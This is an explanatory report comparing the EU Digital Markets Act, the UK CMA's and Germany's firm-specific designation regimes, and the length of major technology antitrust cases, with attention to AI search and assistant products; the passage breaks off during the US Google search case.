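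| Gatekeepers spend €1 billion a year on compliance | CCIA | Extrapolation from one gatekeeper's claims | Feasey and colleagues |
| Compliance costs 15 gatekeepers €21.15 million | European Commission | Forecast from 2020 | Feasey and colleagues |
| Consumers gain €13 billion from lower costs and prices | European Commission | Forecast from 2020 | Feasey and colleagues |
| Many consumers are dissatisfied with their online experience | CCIA | Survey of 5,000 people in 20 EU countries | Brussels Signal |
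| Apple's commissions fell by 10 percentage points, with little benefit to consumers | Apple | Study by the consultancy Analysis Group | Washington Examiner |

CCIA (2025) publicised the €114 billion figure, which is more than 13 times the lowest estimate. Even the lowest estimate may not be a loss to the economy, because a customer who doesn't book with one hotel may book with another. The consumer survey has a more basic flaw, because as far as Feasey and colleagues could tell, a question about people's experiences since 2024 offered only negative answers.

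Bauer and Pandya (2025) concluded in *What About Us?*, based on another survey by the think tank ECIPE and a partner organisation, that the DMA had not improved affordability or privacy or made markets more open. ECIPE disclosed support from industry partners but said they had no influence over the findings. Consumers can say whether they have noticed lower prices, but they are less able to judge whether a new app developer would find it easier to enter the market.

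The Commission's forecasts are not much better. Feasey and colleagues think the Commission underestimated compliance costs, since gatekeepers seem to employ more compliance staff than it expected. The EU's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board found that the Commission had not always sufficiently explained how it calculated the benefits. The 2026 review lists many improvements but doesn't estimate their total value.

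Apple's study may contain the most useful figure in the table. If commissions fell by 10 percentage points, a developer keeps an extra €1 from a €10 purchase. That benefits developers even if they don't cut their prices, and consumers might gain later if developers spend the money on better apps. But the act's supporters can't yet show that apps have become cheaper.

### What two years of data can show

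After one month, choice screens had increased Firefox use by about 12% on iOS but showed no effect on Android. The effects were much larger more than a year later because more people had seen the screens. Early studies can therefore underestimate the benefits of a duty, while some drawbacks, such as a missing feature, appear immediately.

Feasey and colleagues give similar reasons for not expecting a full verdict before the next review in 2029. Gatekeepers are still changing how they comply, businesses hesitate to build products on terms that may change, and users are slow to change their habits. They also argue that the Commission lacks the data it needs, because gatekeepers hold most of it and have little reason to volunteer figures that weaken their case. They want the Commission to require standard figures from every gatekeeper, such as how many people switch services, which would also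 make gatekeepers easier to compare.

Some benefits may stay hidden even with better data. The Commission says it has evidence that gatekeepers dropped problematic plans because it was watching them, but outsiders can't count practices that never began. Pape and Rossi cite a 2024 study by the economist Joel Waldfogel, who found that Amazon's own products lost some of their advantage in its search rankings after the Commission designated the company in September 2023, a change few customers would have noticed.

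The Commission also claims that individual competition cases would have taken longer and cost more to achieve the same results. This is plausible, but the Commission's review doesn't test it. Choice screens show why the comparison is difficult, since authorities had already used competition law to obtain one from Microsoft. For choice screens, the main advantage of the DMA was that a single duty covered Apple and Google at the same time.

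Very little of this evidence concerns AI directly. Microsoft has opened the Copilot button on Windows keyboards to other companies' services, but the Commission doesn't report how many people use it to start a rival assistant. Rivals won't get access to Android's AI functions until 2027. Older results may also become less relevant, because the choice of a default search engine matters less to people who ask a chatbot most of their questions.

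Firefox gained when phones prompted people to choose a browser, while rival mapping services gained nothing when Google merely removed its own links. These findings suggest that access to a wake phrase on Android may attract few users to a rival AI assistant unless something prompts them to try it. The DMA requires choice screens for virtual assistants that the Commission has designated, but so far it has designated none.

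## Duties written for one firm at a time in the United Kingdom and Germany

The DMA gives every gatekeeper the same list of duties, which lawmakers finished before most of today's AI products existed. The United Kingdom and Germany also designate powerful firms in advance, but their authorities decide only afterwards what each firm must do or stop doing. This lets them write duties for AI products that people already use. But it adds a second round of work, and the authority may decide to impose no duties.

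### The British test

In March 2019 an expert panel led by the economist Jason Furman told the British government that many digital markets tend to become dominated by a few large firms. Five years later Parliament passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which allows the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to designate a firm as having strategic market status (SMS) in a particular digital activity linked to the UK.

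The firm's turnover must exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The firm must also have substantial and entrenched market power in the activity and a position of strategic significance, for example because many other businesses depend on it. Unlike under the DMA, user numbers do not create a presumption, so the CMA has to establish market power from evidence, though it does not have to show that the firm has done anything wrong. The CMA must also consider how the activity is likely to change over at least the next five years, which is difficult in AI markets.

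The CMA has nine months to investigate, and a designation lasts five years unless the CMA revokes or extends it. While a designation is in force, the CMA can impose conduct requirements, which Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action* describes as tailored rules for the firm's conduct in the designated activity. Each one must be proportionate and serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency, and the CMA must consult the public before imposing it. Under the act, the CMA must also keep these requirements under review and can change or withdraw them, so it can rewrite a duty about AI search without a new law or designation. A firm that breaks a requirement risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

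### Google Search and its AI features

The CMA opened its investigation into Google Search on 14 January 2025, two weeks after the regime came into force, and designated Google on 10 October, three days before the deadline. The CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025) reports that Google handled more than 90% of general search queries in the UK and Bing less than 5%, and that no traditional search rival had grown materially relative to Google for at least 15 years.

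AI assistants made the five-year forecast harder. ChatGPT received between 1 billion and 2 billion queries in the UK in June 2025 (the CMA published a range to protect confidential figures). Google Search received between five and ten queries a day for each UK resident, or roughly 10 billion to 20 billion a month, so ChatGPT's total was between 5% and 20% of Google's. But many people use ChatGPT to draft or explain things, so the CMA looked only at queries for which an assistant drew on search infrastructure, and found few compared with Google's.

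The CMA also reasoned that Google was well placed to keep assistants from becoming serious competitors in search. Google could add AI to its own results, and it influences how people reach rival services through Android and Chrome. That argument is fairly persuasive because it doesn't depend on which company has the best model. The usage figures are a less reliable guide to the next five years, since ChatGPT's search feature nearly tripled its reported EU audience while the CMA was investigating.

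The CMA defined the designated activity by function, as a service that searches the web, and can draw on other sources, to return information on any subject. This definition covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, a tab in which Google answers questions with AI. If Google replaces its list of links with written answers, the designation will still apply.

The CMA left Google's Gemini assistant out of the designation. It found that some people used Gemini much like a search engine, but that the evidence was mixed and the market for assistants was still small, new and changing quickly. A request to find a plumber is therefore covered in AI Mode but not in Gemini. This boundary is awkward because Google runs both products and can move features between them. The CMA can, however, add Gemini's search uses to the designation after a public consultation, which should be much quicker than starting again.

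### The first duties for Google

In June 2025, while still investigating, the CMA (2025) published a roadmap of measures it might take. One early priority was to legally require choice screens, potentially including AI assistants.

The act allows the CMA to consult on a firm's designation and its duties at the same time, according to the CMA's *Google's general search and search advertising services*. The CMA instead began consulting on Google's duties on 28 January 2026, three and a half months after designating the firm. It proposed four conduct requirements, on publishers, fair ranking, data portability and user choice.

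The first was the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), which it imposed on 3 June. A newspaper usually wants to appear in Google's results, but it may not want Google to use its articles to write answers that let people skip its website. Google must now give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI. It must also attribute that content clearly, give readers a way to reach it, and give publishers figures on how people engage with it in AI features. The CMA expects the controls to strengthen publishers' position in negotiating content deals with Google, according to SCL's *CMA imposes new conduct requirement on Google Search under the DMCC Act*.

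The requirement appears to cover more than the designation does, because it refers to generative AI in general. So a publisher should be able to object to Google using its search content in Gemini, even though the CMA has not designated Gemini.

Two more requirements followed on 17 June. One lets people move their search data to other services. The other, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), makes Google rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. The CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice* lets Google depart from the CMA's interpretation if it can demonstrate that its own approach complies. That should help the requirement keep working as the product changes, though it also gives Google more to argue about.

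The CMA imposed its first requirement almost 17 months after opening the investigation and almost eight months after the designation. The change for publishers may have taken longer. The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* mentions discussions about Google's plans for developing the controls, held while the CMA was considering responses to its proposal.

In June the CMA did not impose the fourth proposal, on user choice, which included a choice screen in Chrome. The first set of duties therefore does more for businesses that depend on Google than for companies trying to replace it. The consumer group Which? (2026) had urged the CMA to move on to measures that could change the market more fundamentally, such as further data sharing and a review of the agreements that give Google its prominent position on devices. It was concerned that the CMA was delaying some of these measures because of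 similar action abroad.

Google, by contrast, argued in its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) that some of the proposals were disproportionate and would harm users, publishers and its own ability to innovate and invest in the UK.

### Microsoft and the rivals to Copilot

The CMA opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software on 14 May 2026 and proposed on 16 October to designate the company. According to *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (Woollacott, 2026), the proposal covers five activities: personal computer operating systems, productivity software, security software, server operating systems and relational databases. The CMA attributed much of Microsoft's strength to the difficulty of switching. Customers who already have some Microsoft products have commercial reasons to buy more, and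 the products work especially well together.

Microsoft sells its AI assistant, Copilot, to the same customers. A rival assistant for office work has to read a company's documents, emails and calendars and follow the company's rules about who may see them. At many companies, all of these are stored in Microsoft's software. Price may also be an obstacle. *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the CMA is concerned that customers will not buy an alternative when Microsoft's package already includes similar features. The CMA is also examining whether other AI providers can compete with Copilot on equal terms.

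Microsoft replied that all its products, including Copilot, are open and work with competing services. In its response to the opening of the case, it also rejected the CMA's decision to group the five activities together, saying that each serves a distinct purpose and that they do not form any kind of unitary "ecosystem". But an anonymous provider of AI services (2026) argued to the CMA that business customers use Microsoft's applications, security tools, cloud and AI as one system, and that the investigation should include AI functions embedded in them.

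The AI provider has the better argument about assistants. If the CMA designated only the productivity software, it might give a rival access to documents but not to the identity system that determines which documents an employee may open. Including databases in the group is harder to justify, because a customer's choice of database may have little to do with Copilot. The CMA responds that Microsoft has a strong position in each of the five areas, so the case does not depend entirely on the links between them.

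The CMA published the responses to its proposal on 2 December and must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). Designation would not give Copilot's rivals any new access on that date. If the CMA then took as long as it did with Google, the first requirement would come in about October 2027, 17 months after the investigation began. The Open Cloud Coalition, which campaigns for more competition in cloud services, asked the CMA to avoid this delay by consulting on duties during the investigation. It also wanted a roadmap alongside the proposed decision, as in the earlier cases. In *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026), the CMA promised to set out its intentions during the investigation but did not say when.

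### Germany's Section 19a

Germany adopted its version in January 2021, before the DMA existed. Under Section 19a of the German Competition Act, the Bundeskartellamt, the national competition authority, first decides whether a company is of "paramount significance for competition across markets". It considers the company's finances, its access to data, its presence at several levels of a supply chain, and how much other businesses depend on it. The authority can also consider dominance in a market, but it can act without formally establishing it, as the International Bar Association's *Digital platform regulation* explains.

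The courts have made this first stage easier for the authority. Appeals go straight to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which rejected Apple's on 18 March 2025. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*, the court held that the authority only has to show that a company has the strategic and competitive means to harm or endanger competition, not that its conduct already does so.

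In Germany, a designation lasts five years and forbids nothing by itself. The authority needs a second decision to prohibit particular conduct, which it chooses for each company from types listed in the law, such as favouring the company's own services or obstructing interoperability. The company can argue that its conduct is objectively justified, but it bears the burden of proof.

| | EU (DMA) | United Kingdom | Germany |
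|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority designates | A firm's listed services | A firm's digital activity | A whole company |
| Who determines the duties | Lawmakers | The CMA | The authority, from types of conduct in the law |
| When duties begin to bind | Six months after designation | After a separate decision | After a separate decision |
| Length of designation | Indefinite, with a review at least every three years | Five years | Five years |

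Designating a whole company is useful when it adds AI to many products at once. The Bundeskartellamt opened its examination of Microsoft in March 2023. Trends MENA reported that the authority's president, Andreas Mundt, pointed to Windows, Office, Microsoft's cloud services and its recent integration of AI applications. Reuters' *German competition watchdog vows closer eye on Microsoft* (2024) reported the designation on 30 September 2024. The authority can act against Microsoft's conduct without first deciding whether Copilot is a virtual assistant, an office program or part of a cloud service.

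But reaching that point took 18 months, and nothing had yet been prohibited. Microsoft released the business version of Copilot in November 2023, about seven months into the examination.

The Bundeskartellamt was faster to designate Google, taking about seven months in 2021, but the second stage was slow. It began examining Google's terms for its map services in June 2022, and it also objected to the way Google bundled maps, an app store and a voice assistant for carmakers. Google agreed to change these practices in April 2025, almost three years after the maps investigation began and almost four after the designation process started. Noerr's *Private enforcement against digital companies in Germany on the rise* (2026) describes the result as Google abandoning anti-competitive "tying" practices.

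The Bundeskartellamt says in *Proceedings against large digital companies* that Section 19a lets it intervene earlier and more effectively. It can act earlier because it need not wait for a company to become dominant in each market. The Google case suggests that deciding what a company must change can still take years. Amazon, which the authority has also designated, argues that Germany is falling noticeably behind in digital development and wants the government to check whether its regulation serves its purpose. That complaint does not show that Section 19a caused the lag, since Germany has had the provision only since 2021.

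### Better-fitting duties, but later

The publisher requirement is the best evidence for writing duties after designation. The DMA has no duty that expressly covers search engines using publishers' articles to write their own answers, because lawmakers drafted its list of duties before Google offered AI Overviews. The European Commission opened an Article 102 investigation into this practice in December 2025. Six months later, the CMA had imposed a requirement covering the same practice, without having to prove an abuse.

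The length of the delay also depends on whether one counts to the date a duty becomes binding or the date its content is specified. Google's DMA duties became binding six months after designation, two months sooner than the first British requirement. But the Commission took until July 2026, almost three years after it designated Google Search, to specify what the search-data duty required. British conduct requirements are fairly specific from the start, so the CMA does some of the work before a requirement takes effect that the Commission does afterwards. The comparison is slightly tilted in the CMA's favour, because giving competitors search data is technically harder than giving publishers an opt-out, and the CMA has not yet required anything like the search-data duty.

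A more important difference is that delay favours the firm under the UK system. While the Commission and Google argued over search data, Google was already under a duty and could be fined for failing to comply. In the UK, Google had strategic market status between October 2025 and June 2026 but no conduct requirement to obey. Microsoft would be in the same position after a designation in February. A firm in this position has good reason to contest every detail of a proposed duty, because it can continue as before until the CMA finishes.

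The CMA could shorten this period by preparing duties during the investigation. That would waste some effort if it decided against designation, and it might suggest that the CMA had already made up its mind. These drawbacks seem modest given that a designation lasts only five years. In Google's case, almost eight months of the five years had passed before the CMA imposed the first duty.

### Choosing which firms to pursue

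The British system also depends on the CMA's willingness to use it. On 31 March 2026 the CMA announced the Microsoft software case but declined, at least for now, to investigate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* called the cloud decision a surprise and asked whether the authority was under-using its powers. The European Commission designated both cloud services that December.

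The CMA defended its choice as a way to have the greatest impact "as quickly and proportionately as possible". Amazon and Microsoft had agreed to take steps on interoperability and egress fees, which customers pay to move data out of a cloud. Those steps could help British customers sooner than an investigation, which might have led to a first duty in late 2027. The CMA's board planned to review progress after six months, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*.

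The Open Cloud Coalition sees the same history as a failure. The CMA completed a long market investigation into cloud computing under its older powers, but instead of ordering remedies, it recommended that its own digital markets team consider a further investigation. The coalition argues that the CMA would have imposed some remedies a year earlier if the new regime had not existed. This is plausible, because the older powers allowed it to do so.

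The CMA has taken a similar approach to phones. It designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms in October 2025, then obtained voluntary commitments from both in February 2026 on how they review and rank apps. Steptoe's *The tiger awakes* reports that Apple's commitments also gave developers a way to request access to iPhone and iPad functions. Commitments avoid months of consultation on a formal requirement, but a right to request access is much weaker than the Commission's order that Google open 11 Android features. If Apple refused a British AI developer's request, the developer would need the CMA to take further action.

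Political pressure makes this discretion more of a concern. The government's 2025 strategic steer, a formal statement of priorities for the CMA, emphasises economic growth and investment. In January 2025, a week after the Google investigation opened, ministers replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business. This does not show that ministers decided any particular case, and the CMA later designated both Google and Apple. But a developer deciding whether to build a rival to Copilot has to guess how willing the CMA will be to act in two or three years.

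The DMA reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it. The Commission also chose when to investigate cloud computing, and it let talks over Google's search data run for about two years. But it cannot excuse a gatekeeper from the listed duties because its own priorities have changed, whereas in the UK the CMA may never write a duty if its priorities change.

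## How long technology antitrust cases take, stage by stage

When no designation covers a firm's conduct, an authority has to bring a case. A full case starts with a complaint and goes through investigation, formal charges, a decision or trial, a remedy and appeals before the product changes. But some companies change their products before any ruling against them, and others are still disputing the remedy after losing in court.

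### Why each stage takes time

The chipmaker AMD complained to the European Commission about its rival Intel in October 2000 and added new allegations in November 2003. The Commission began investigating those allegations in May 2004, according to the General Court of the European Union's *Intel Corporation v Commission* (2022). The authority has to find out whether the complainant lost business because it was excluded or because its rival had a better product. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2015) notes that these inquiries have no legal deadline.

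Investigators then gather documents and question customers, partly to define the market. In the Google Shopping case, the Commission had to show that general search engines and comparison-shopping sites belong to separate markets, even though people use both to find products. In the US case against Microsoft, the government lost one of its claims on appeal largely because it had not properly defined a market for browsers.

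Effects can be even harder to prove. Intel gave computer makers rebates for buying all or almost all of their processors from it. The Commission calculated how low a price an equally efficient rival would have had to offer to compensate a computer maker for losing a rebate.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a computer maker needs 100 chips. Intel charges €100 each, or €90 if it supplies all of them. If the maker buys 20 from AMD, it pays Intel €8,000 for the other 80, so AMD must supply its 20 for €1,000, or €50 each, to match Intel's total of €9,000. If a chip costs €60 to make, even an equally efficient rival would lose money. But if the maker could switch 40 chips, AMD could charge €75 each and make a profit. Whether an equally efficient rival could match the discount without losing money therefore depends on an estimate of how much the customer could have switched, which both sides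 have good reason to dispute.

Before ruling against a firm, the Commission must set out its charges in a statement of objections, give the firm access to the file and consider its reply. Intel took more than five months to answer the first statement, issued in July 2007. When the Commission added objections a year later, Intel asked a court to suspend the procedure while it sought documents from a lawsuit in the United States. The court refused in January 2009, and the Commission issued its decision that May.

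These rights slow cases down, and firms can use them to obstruct, but they also have legitimate uses. The Commission took no minutes of a 2006 meeting with one of Intel's customers, and did not give Intel a version of an official's internal note about it until December 2008. Intel, facing a fine of €1.06 billion, could reasonably want to know what its customer had told the investigators.

In Europe, the Commission makes the first decision, which a firm can challenge at the General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. In the United States, the government generally has to persuade a judge before it can impose a remedy.

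### The length of seven cases

| Case | Start | First ruling on liability | Latest ruling counted | Years to first ruling | Years to latest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US v. Microsoft | May 1998 | April 2000 | June 2004 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| Microsoft (EU) | December 1998 | March 2004 | September 2007 | 5.3 | 8.8 |
| Google Shopping (EU) | November 2009 | June 2017 | September 2024 | 7.6 | 14.8 |
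| Google Android (EU) | April 2015 | July 2018 | July 2026 | 3.3 | 11.2 |
| Intel (EU) | October 2000 | May 2009 | December 2025 | 8.6 | 25.1 |
| US v. Google (search) | October 2020 | August 2024 | September 2025 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| FTC v. Meta | December 2020 | November 2025 | November 2025 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The table makes the American cases look somewhat shorter than they are, because it counts from the filing of the lawsuit and leaves out earlier investigations. It counts Google Android from the opening of proceedings, but the other European cases from the first complaint. PPC Land's *Google loses efficiency test defense* (2026) calls Android a thirteen-year fight, which would put its start in 2013. The cases in the table are unusually prominent and hard-fought, so they are a poor guide to how long an ordinary case takes.

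The final column overstates the wait for a product change, especially in Europe. Google changed its terms for Android phone makers in October 2018, three months after the Commission's decision and almost eight years before its last appeal failed. In the American Microsoft case, by contrast, the trial judge suspended his break-up order while the company appealed, and the break-up never happened.

The Intel case is an extreme example of a dispute that outlived the conduct at issue. The Commission found that Intel's illegal practices ran from October 2002 to December 2007, so they had ended before its decision. AMD settled its private claims against Intel in November 2009 for $1.25 billion. Much of the later litigation concerned whether the Commission had to prove that Intel's rebates could exclude rivals, and whether it had done so.

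In the Intel case, the General Court first held that the Commission did not need to analyse the circumstances of each rebate. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2017 and sent the case back. In 2022 the General Court annulled much of the Commission's decision because the Commission had not sufficiently proved some of the conduct, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in 2024. Bougette and colleagues use the case to illustrate the drawback of analysing effects, which can reduce mistaken findings but also lead to long proceedings and annulments.

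The part of the decision that survived was about payments to HP, Acer and Lenovo to delay, cancel or restrict sales of computers with AMD chips. The Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million for those payments in 2023, and the General Court cut it to €237 million, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025). Macfarlanes' *Intel saga may finally be at an end* suggests this ruling may end the proceedings.

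By then the chip industry was very different. ITPro's *Intel just won a 15-year legal battle against EU* reports that Intel fell from second to fourteenth among semiconductor companies by market value between 2020 and 2024, while demand for AI greatly increased Nvidia's sales.

### Microsoft and the browser

In May 1998, the US government and a group of states accused Microsoft of illegally protecting Windows, which ran on the great majority of personal computers, from Netscape's Navigator browser and Sun Microsystems' Java programming system. If developers could write programs for Navigator or Java instead of Windows, people might eventually be able to use those programs on any operating system.

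The government alleged that Microsoft stopped computer makers from removing its browser, Internet Explorer, and built it into Windows so it was hard to remove. Microsoft also made deals with internet access providers to favour Internet Explorer over Navigator, and misled Java developers about whether programs made with its tools would work on other systems.

The trial judge moved quickly, starting the trial five months after the filing. He limited each side to 12 main witnesses and took most of their testimony in writing, according to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001). He issued his findings of fact in November 1999 and, after nearly four months of failed mediation, ruled against Microsoft in April 2000. Two months later he ordered the company to split into separate businesses for operating systems and applications.

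The trial judge had adopted the government's break-up proposal without hearing evidence on it. In June 2001 the appeals court upheld the central finding that Microsoft had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in operating systems, but threw out the break-up order. It criticised the lack of a hearing and the judge's secret interviews with journalists. The order would have had to change anyway, because the court had rejected some of the findings behind it. A different judge approved a settlement only in November 2002.

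The appeals court thought the case had moved fast for its size, reaching appeal three years after filing. But more than six years had passed since the first disputed conduct, and the judges wrote that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". They warned that companies, products and the market will probably have changed dramatically by the time a court can assess liability. Innovation may have made the original practice obsolete, though that doesn't mean it was harmless. To restore competition, a court may also have to redesign a market that is still changing.

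AOL bought Netscape in March 1999, during the Microsoft antitrust trial, and Internet Explorer had more than 90% of browser use by the time the judge approved the settlement. The settlement let computer makers promote other browsers and hide the icons for Microsoft's own. It also required Microsoft to disclose technical information to rival developers. Massachusetts wanted a stronger remedy, but the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the outcome in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts, ex rel. v. Microsoft Corporation* (2004).

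The remedy did not restore Netscape as a competitor. Firefox and Chrome later revived competition between browsers, but people mostly downloaded them, so the new rights for computer makers probably explain only part of the revival. Windows still ran on about nine in ten personal computers a decade after the settlement. The case's defenders argue that it made Microsoft too cautious to use Internet Explorer against the young Google. This is plausible, since Google depended on people who used Microsoft's browser, but nobody can observe what Microsoft would have done without the lawsuit.

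### Microsoft's servers and media player in Europe

Sun Microsystems complained to the European Commission in December 1998 that Microsoft was withholding information Sun's servers needed to work properly with Windows computers. The Commission also investigated Microsoft for including its media player in Windows. In March 2004 it fined Microsoft €497 million, ordered it to share the server information and required it to offer a version of Windows without the player. Sun settled with Microsoft the following month.

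The media player remedy was ineffective almost from the start. Microsoft released the version of Windows without Media Player in 2005 at the same price as the full one, and hardly anybody bought it. By the time Microsoft lost in court in September 2007, Apple's iTunes and online video had made the preinstalled player much less important.

The server remedy took longer to implement than the media player order but did not go out of date as that order had, because businesses still had large networks of Windows computers. The Commission imposed two further fines because Microsoft's documentation was inadequate and its prices were too high. Microsoft agreed to workable terms only in October 2007, almost nine years after Sun's complaint. Two months later, the developers of Samba, free software that lets other servers work with Windows computers, obtained the documentation.

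### Google Shopping

In November 2009, the British comparison-shopping site Foundem complained that Google demoted such sites in its search results while placing its own comparison-shopping service prominently, according to Mallesons' *Not the result Google was searching for following expensive EC shopping spree*. Google also exempted its service from the ranking methods it applied to rivals. The Commission later found that traffic to certain rival sites had fallen suddenly after demotions, by 85% in the United Kingdom and 92% in Germany.

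The Commission opened proceedings against Google in November 2010 and then tried to settle. Google offered three sets of commitments between April 2013 and January 2014. In the summer of 2014, the Commission told complainants that it intended to reject their complaints because the third set could address its concerns. Nineteen of them sent observations, and that September the Commission decided that it could not accept the offer. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2021) gives these dates. The settlement attempt took almost 18 months from the Commission's preliminary assessment. The Commission did not issue formal charges until April 2015, and it reached its decision 26 months later.

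Google had redesigned its shopping results in the meantime. They began as free listings from a database supplied by sellers. Google added pictures, changed the name from Froogle to Product Search, and in 2011 introduced groups of paid product advertisements in Europe. In 2013 it removed the free listings from its main European results pages and kept the paid ones. The Commission could still pursue the case because it objected to the preferential placement, which had continued through the redesigns.

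The June 2017 decision fined Google €2.42 billion and gave it 90 days to end the conduct. That September, Google began letting rival comparison services bid for places in its box of product advertisements. But most of these advertisements take shoppers directly to a merchant, so a comparison service can earn money by placing advertisements for merchants without attracting visitors to its own website. PPC Land's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026) reports that advertisements linking to the comparison services themselves make up an insignificant fraction of the places.

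Google maintained that its 2017 changes complied with the decision, but several rivals disagreed. PPC Land reports that a Stockholm court awarded damages to Klarna, which owns the comparison site PriceRunner, and found that the abuse had never stopped. In July 2026, the Commission found that Google still favoured its own comparison-shopping services, in breach of the DMA. The DMA uses a different test, so this finding doesn't prove that Google had violated the 2017 order. But the 2017 remedy had not led to equal treatment, and the market had changed by then, with many shoppers starting their searches on Amazon.

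The Court of Justice upheld the fine in September 2024 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024), almost 15 years after Foundem's complaint. The late victory was useful for other cases and for damages claims, but of limited help to a comparison site that had closed for lack of visitors.

### Would cases have been slower than the DMA?

The European Commission has pursued Google's treatment of comparison-shopping services under both antitrust law and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which allows a fairly direct test of the Commission's claim that individual cases would have been slower. The table starts the DMA timeline at the Commission's proposal in December 2020, so it includes the time needed to pass and apply the law.

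| | Article 102 | DMA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Complaint, November 2009 | Proposal, December 2020 |
| First changes for the law in question | September 2017 (7.8 years) | By March 2024 (3.2 years) |
| Decision finding a breach | June 2017 (7.6 years) | July 2026 (5.6 years) |
| Investigation, from opening to decision | 6.6 years | 2.3 years |

The DMA was faster than Article 102 on every measure, but the size of the difference depends on what is counted. The DMA investigation took about a third as long. Including the time needed to pass and apply the law, the DMA decision came two years sooner, or one year sooner if the Article 102 count begins when the Commission opened proceedings.

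The investigation was shorter partly because the Commission did not have to define a market or prove harm. Google argued that a service counts as similar to its own only if users treat it as an alternative. The Commission rejected this and compared what the services do.

Respecting the rights of defence still took time. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) records four requests for information, one of which Google answered in five instalments over more than two months. The Commission sent its preliminary findings after 12 months and reached a decision 16 months later. Google's advisers spent about two weeks of those 16 months examining documents at the Commission, so access to the file explains only a small part of that time.

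The DMA decision was also broader than the 2017 decision, which concerned only shopping. It covered nine of Google's services, including flights, hotels and translation. The DMA is already law, so a future dispute over ranking will not have to wait for legislation.

The DMA drew on the cases it was supposed to improve on. Its ban on self-preferencing in rankings closely follows Google Shopping. Its rules on default apps and choice screens draw on the Android case, and its interoperability duty resembles the server remedy in the European Microsoft case. An investigation into Amazon's use of sellers' data preceded a similar ban in the DMA. Lawmakers could write these duties fairly quickly because investigators had already spent years studying the conduct. The ban on self-preferencing became binding more than 14 years after Foundem's complaint.

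A second antitrust case can also benefit from the first. In December 2007, three months after Microsoft lost in court over its media player, the browser company Opera complained that Microsoft included Internet Explorer in Windows. Microsoft agreed to binding commitments in December 2009, and the browser choice screen appeared in March 2010, 27 months after the complaint. The DMA investigation into Google's rankings took slightly longer. Microsoft later failed to show the screen to millions of users for more than a year, and the Commission fined it €561 million in 2013.

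The Android case also led to new terms for phone makers within about three and a half years of its formal opening, only slightly longer than the EU took to propose the DMA, pass it and apply its first duties.

The Commission's claim is therefore probably right for the DMA as a whole. The Commission would have had trouble running separate cases on every listed practice at once, and the companies would have contested many of them for years. For a single practice, the DMA's advantage is smaller and less certain, because a firm that agrees to settle under Article 102 can change its product as quickly as one that fights the Commission under the DMA. For a new practice that the listed duties do not cover, the DMA may offer no advantage.

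### What cases achieve before they end

Supporters of case-by-case enforcement reply that the date of the last judgment is the wrong measure, because a case can change firms' conduct and establish law before it ends. The American appeals court argued similarly in 2001 that the government still has an interest in clarifying what the law allows, even when a market has changed too much for a good remedy. It added that the threat of private damages claims should deter firms from testing the law's limits.

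Microsoft paid AOL $750 million in 2003 to settle a claim over Netscape. The 2001 Microsoft ruling has also influenced later cases. Hylton (2015) argued in *Microsoft after Fifteen Years* that the ruling laid the groundwork for international antitrust enforcement in high technology and would become more significant.

Precedent can also support designation. After the General Court upheld most of the Android decision in 2022, law professor Nicolas Petit described antitrust proceedings as a "backstop threat" that could encourage rapid compliance with the DMA, as The Express Tribune's *Google loses challenge against EU antitrust decision, other probes loom* reports.

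Evidence on whether pending cases deter conduct is mixed. Google offered commitments on shopping while the Commission was investigating, but it kept giving its own service special placement until after the decision. Microsoft settled an antitrust suit over its software licences that was filed in 1994, but the government took the company back to court within a few years. A firm may reasonably decide that several more years of profits are worth the risk of a fine.

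Precedent is a more reliable benefit. Google's Android contracts required phone makers that wanted its app store to install Google Search and Chrome. Other terms barred them from selling phones with unapproved versions of Android. In July 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted in *Google Android* (2026) that people tend to stay with preinstalled apps. It also held that the Commission does not always have to show that a practice could exclude an equally efficient rival, or to reconstruct how the market would have developed without that practice.

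The same reasoning could apply to a contract that requires phone makers to install one company's AI assistant. An authority would still have to prove dominance and examine how the contract worked, but it would have a good answer to two arguments that Google spent years making. The developer of a rival assistant could therefore benefit from a case about search engines and browsers.

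## What courts do when the market changes during a case

The US government sued Google in October 2020 and Facebook, now called Meta, two months later. The main 2025 rulings came almost five years after each case began, and both markets changed a great deal in the meantime. In the Google case, the judge extended the remedy to AI chatbots, which few people had used when the case began. In the Meta case, the government lost because Facebook and Instagram had come to compete with TikTok and YouTube.

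### How chatbots entered the Google case

The Justice Department and 11 states accused Google of protecting its search monopoly by paying to be the default search engine. In 2021, Google paid more than $26 billion under contracts with phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers such as Apple. About half of all American search queries came through defaults covered by these contracts. On 5 August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the contracts were illegal, partly because they kept rivals from receiving the queries they needed to improve.

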